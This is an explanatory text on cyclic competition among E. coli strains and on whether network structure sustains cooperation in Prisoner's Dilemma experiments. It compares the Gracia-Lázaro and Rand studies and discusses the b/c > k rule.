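In 2002 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested the effect of mixing on toxin-producing, sensitive and resistant strains of *E. coli*. Stanford University's *'Rock-paper-scissors' preserves biodiversity in bacterial neighborhoods* explains why the strains form a cycle. The toxin kills sensitive bacteria, entering through a surface molecule that also lets in nutrients. A mutation has altered this molecule in resistant bacteria, so they grow more slowly than sensitive ones. Resistant bacteria still grow faster than producers because they don't have the burden of making the toxin.

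Kerr and colleagues grew the three strains together in three environments and moved a sample to fresh nutrients every 24 hours, or about every ten generations. They ran three copies of each environment for a week, which is about 66 generations.

| Environment | Daily transfer | Strains left after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed plate | One press onto velvet, which keeps the spatial pattern | All three |
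| Mixed plate | Four presses at different angles | Resistant |
| Shaken flask | A sample of the liquid | Resistant |

On the undisturbed plates, photographs showed resistant bacteria advancing on producers and producers advancing on sensitive bacteria. The photographs could not show whether sensitive bacteria advanced on resistant ones, because the two grew equally dense. But the number of sensitive bacteria did not fall steadily, so they were presumably gaining ground from the resistant strain. On the mixed plates and in the flasks, the sensitive strain and the producers fell below detectable levels. Repeating the experiment with other starting proportions and arrangements gave the same results.

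The mixed plates separate the effect of mixing from the effect of growing in a liquid rather than on a surface. Mixing once in ten generations produced nearly the same outcome as constant shaking.

Chance acting on closed orbits can't explain how quickly the flasks lost strains, although Reichenbach and colleagues say the loss agrees qualitatively with their theory of chance extinction. In a population of a million, extinction would take about 620,000 generations on average, and a flask contains far more than a million bacteria. The well-mixed cycle of these strains must therefore be unstable. In computer simulations by Kerr and colleagues, producers spread through a mixed population and quickly eliminated the sensitive strain, and the resistant strain then displaced the producers.

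*Spatial structure*, a 2026 review of microbial communities, explains why producers do so badly in a mixture when they are rare. Making the toxin lowers their own fitness, but any cell can grow in the space it clears, so killing sensitive bacteria is a public good. On a plate, the toxin stays close to the cells that released it, so their own offspring can fill that space.

The experiment shows coexistence only for a week, because Kerr and colleagues stopped it when the sensitive strain had begun to produce new resistant mutants. Such a mutation adds a strategy that the model doesn't contain, and it could change the outcome if the new mutants grow faster than the original resistant strain.

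Later experiments have changed the details of the cycle. *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions*, published in 2020, reports an experiment with three engineered strains of *E. coli*, each producing a different toxin and immune to the toxin of the strain it attacks. The toxins were not equally strong, and the weakest strain came to dominate. The cyclic equations offer a partial explanation. If A takes over B at twice the rate of the other two encounters, the equilibrium shares are 25 per cent each for A and B, and 50 per cent for C. A's stronger attack helps C, the type that beats A, because it reduces the number of B, the type that beats C.

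*Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains* (2023) used a producing, a sensitive and a resistant strain, as Kerr and colleagues had done. The strains' growth rates had the same order in all three nutrient media, but the producers' disadvantage compared with the sensitive strain varied between media. The payoffs can therefore depend on the nutrients even when the strains are the same.

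### Unequal numbers of neighbours

In most social networks, a few people have many more neighbours than most others do. In simulations with strong selection, this inequality often helps contributors, because players add up their payoffs and those with many neighbours play more games.

Suppose that helping a neighbour lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the neighbour's by 3, and that half of everyone's neighbours contribute. A contributor with 20 neighbours earns 30 − 20 = 10, while a free-rider with two neighbours earns 3. The free-rider is likely to copy the contributor, even though contributing is the worse choice for any given set of neighbours. As more of its neighbours start to contribute, the contributor earns still more. A well-connected free-rider also attracts imitators at first, but each neighbour that copies it stops helping it.

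This advantage depends on a low cost of playing. *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* adds a cost for taking part in each game. If that cost is 1, the contributor in the example ends with −10 and the free-rider with 1, so the well-connected contributor is no longer worth copying. On a regular network, the same cost would make no difference, because everyone plays the same number of games.

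Exact calculations by Allen and colleagues showed that, under weak selection, unequal numbers of neighbours usually put contributors at a disadvantage. Redrawing partners doesn't remove the inequality, because a person who meets 20 new strangers in each round still plays ten times as many games as someone who meets two.

### A large experiment in which the network made no difference

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) tested 1,229 people on two networks: 625 on a 25 by 25 lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 on an irregular network with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. Two contributors earned 7 units each, a free-rider earned 10 from a contributor, and nobody earned anything from a free-rider. Each person chose one action for all neighbours, then saw the neighbours' actions and payoffs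 per game.

On both networks, about 60 per cent of people contributed at first. The figure soon fell to about 40 per cent and then drifted down to about 30 per cent over 51 rounds. Contribution rates on the two networks were almost identical throughout. In a further 59 rounds, the computer reshuffled everyone's neighbours every round, and contributions started at the low level and stayed low.

The comparison between the two networks is more informative than the comparison with reshuffling. The same people played both phases, so their low contributions at the start of the reshuffled phase may partly reflect their experience in the earlier phase.

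Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that differences in payoff did not predict what individuals did next. People who had just contributed were more likely to contribute again if many of their neighbours had contributed. People who had just free-ridden responded less to their neighbours' choices and, if anything, were less likely to contribute when more of their neighbours had. This pattern is known as moody conditional cooperation. Some people contributed, or free-rode, almost regardless of what their neighbours did.

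Gracia-Lázaro (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, had predicted that such a mixture of behaviours would make contributions equally common on a network and in a well-mixed population. The reason is easier to see in a simpler case, where everyone's probability of contributing rises linearly with the share of their neighbours who contributed last time, regardless of what they did themselves. On a regular network, the average of this share over all players equals the share of contributors in the whole population, so the expected number of contributions in the next round doesn't depend on who is next to whom.

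With moody conditional cooperation, the arrangement of players can matter, but probably not much, because people who respond to their neighbours without copying their strategies hardly form clusters. In an invented example that resembles the observed behaviour, people contribute with probability 0.2 after free-riding and 0.4 + 0.4y after contributing, where y is the share of their neighbours who contributed. A well-mixed population then settles at 29.3 per cent contributors. On a lattice with four neighbours, a linear approximation gives a correlation between neighbours of only about 0.02, compared with 0.33 for copying under pair approximation, and contributions rise to just 29.6 per cent.

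### An experiment in which it did

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, suspected that most earlier experiments had used payoffs under which contributing could not persist, and they tested the b/c > k rule directly. They placed players on a virtual ring and linked each to the nearest one, two or three people on each side. Contributing cost 10 units per neighbour and gave each neighbour b units. After each round, players saw their neighbours' choices and total payoffs.

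The first experiment had 109 students, in 13 sessions of about eight people each. With two neighbours and b/c = 6, contributions on a fixed ring did not decline significantly over 50 rounds. When the computer reshuffled everyone's position before each round, contributions fell, and in the second half of the game they were significantly lower than on the fixed ring.

The second experiment had 1,163 people, recruited online, in 48 sessions of about 24. It combined three numbers of neighbours with three benefit-to-cost ratios, all on fixed rings:

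| | b/c = 2 | b/c = 4 | b/c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 neighbours | equal to k | above k | above k |
| 4 neighbours | below k | equal to k | above k |
| 6 neighbours | below k | below k | equal to k |

Contributions levelled off in the second half of the 15 rounds when b/c was above k, but kept falling otherwise. In the last round, contributions differed significantly between b/c above k and b/c equal to k, but not between b/c equal to k and b/c below it. Contributors formed clusters only when b/c was above k, and free-riders earned significantly more than contributors except in that condition. Reshuffling made contributions decline even when b/c was above k.

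The b/c > k rule applies to very large populations, and these sessions were small. The exact threshold for finite regular networks is (N − 2)/(N/k − 2). In a session of 24 people, this is 2.2 for two neighbours, 5.5 for four and 11 for six. The same three combinations are still favourable, but the one with four neighbours and b/c = 6 only just exceeds its threshold. It wouldn't in a session of 20 people or fewer, and the smallest session had 15.

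People also switch strategy spontaneously, which breaks up clusters. Rand and colleagues found that contributors surrounded by contributors began to free-ride 5.1 per cent of the time when b/c was above k and 14.1 per cent otherwise. If 5.1 per cent of decisions are spontaneous switches, the required b/c rises in theory from 2 to 3.35 for two neighbours and from 4 to 4.99 for four. The combinations of b/c and k in which contributions lasted still meet these higher thresholds.

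### Why the two experiments disagree

Low benefits can explain most of the earlier failures. Rand and colleagues list experiments with b/c = 3 and four neighbours, with b/c = 2 and an average of 3.25 neighbours, and with an equivalent b/c of 5.67 and eight neighbours. Contributions declined in all of these experiments, as the rule predicts.

It can't explain the result of Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues. Their payoffs are equivalent to b/c = 5.67, which is above the lattice's four neighbours per player. It is also above the exact threshold for 625 players, 4.04, so the population was not too small. Rand and colleagues object that the experiment was run only once on each network, so the 1,229 participants provide two independent observations. They also suggest that the participants, who were high-school students, may have experimented more. A spontaneous switching rate somewhat above 5.1 per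 cent could raise the threshold past 5.67.

The other explanation is that people updated their strategies differently in the two experiments. The b/c > k rule was derived for players who copy successful neighbours, and the high-school students showed no sign of doing that. If people respond to how many neighbours contributed and ignore payoffs, meeting the rule's condition shouldn't help cooperation. Missing payoff information can't explain the difference, since both experiments showed people what their neighbours earned. It may explain some other failures, because several of the earlier experiments did not show neighbours' earnings.

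Rand and colleagues suggest that the rule might also work for people who don't copy others. When b/c is above k, a single contributing neighbour covers the cost of contributing, so people who contribute as long as they don't lose money would keep contributing. This explanation fits their own data but not the large experiment. There, contributing to a free-rider paid zero, so contributors could never make a loss, yet contributions still fell to 30 per cent.

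Reciprocity is harder to rule out. On a fixed network, people can reward or punish the same neighbours in later rounds, and reshuffling prevents this as well as breaking up clusters. Reciprocity should also work best when benefits are high and neighbours are few, the same conditions that put b/c above k. Rand and colleagues reply that contributions declined in many other games with fixed neighbours, and that their results hold when they control for b/c. This shows that repetition alone is not enough to sustain contributions, but not that people were copying their more successful neighbours.

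Two other publications also emphasize updating. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) attributes moody conditional cooperation to reinforcement learning, in which people repeat actions that have worked well for them, rather than to comparing their payoffs with their neighbours'. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a 2021 review, lists low benefits, the initial positions of contributors and conditional cooperation among the possible reasons experiments and theory disagree. It concludes that networks neither help nor harm contributions in general, and their effect depends on how individuals update. A direct test would keep the network and payoffs the same and vary only whether people can see what their neighbours earn.
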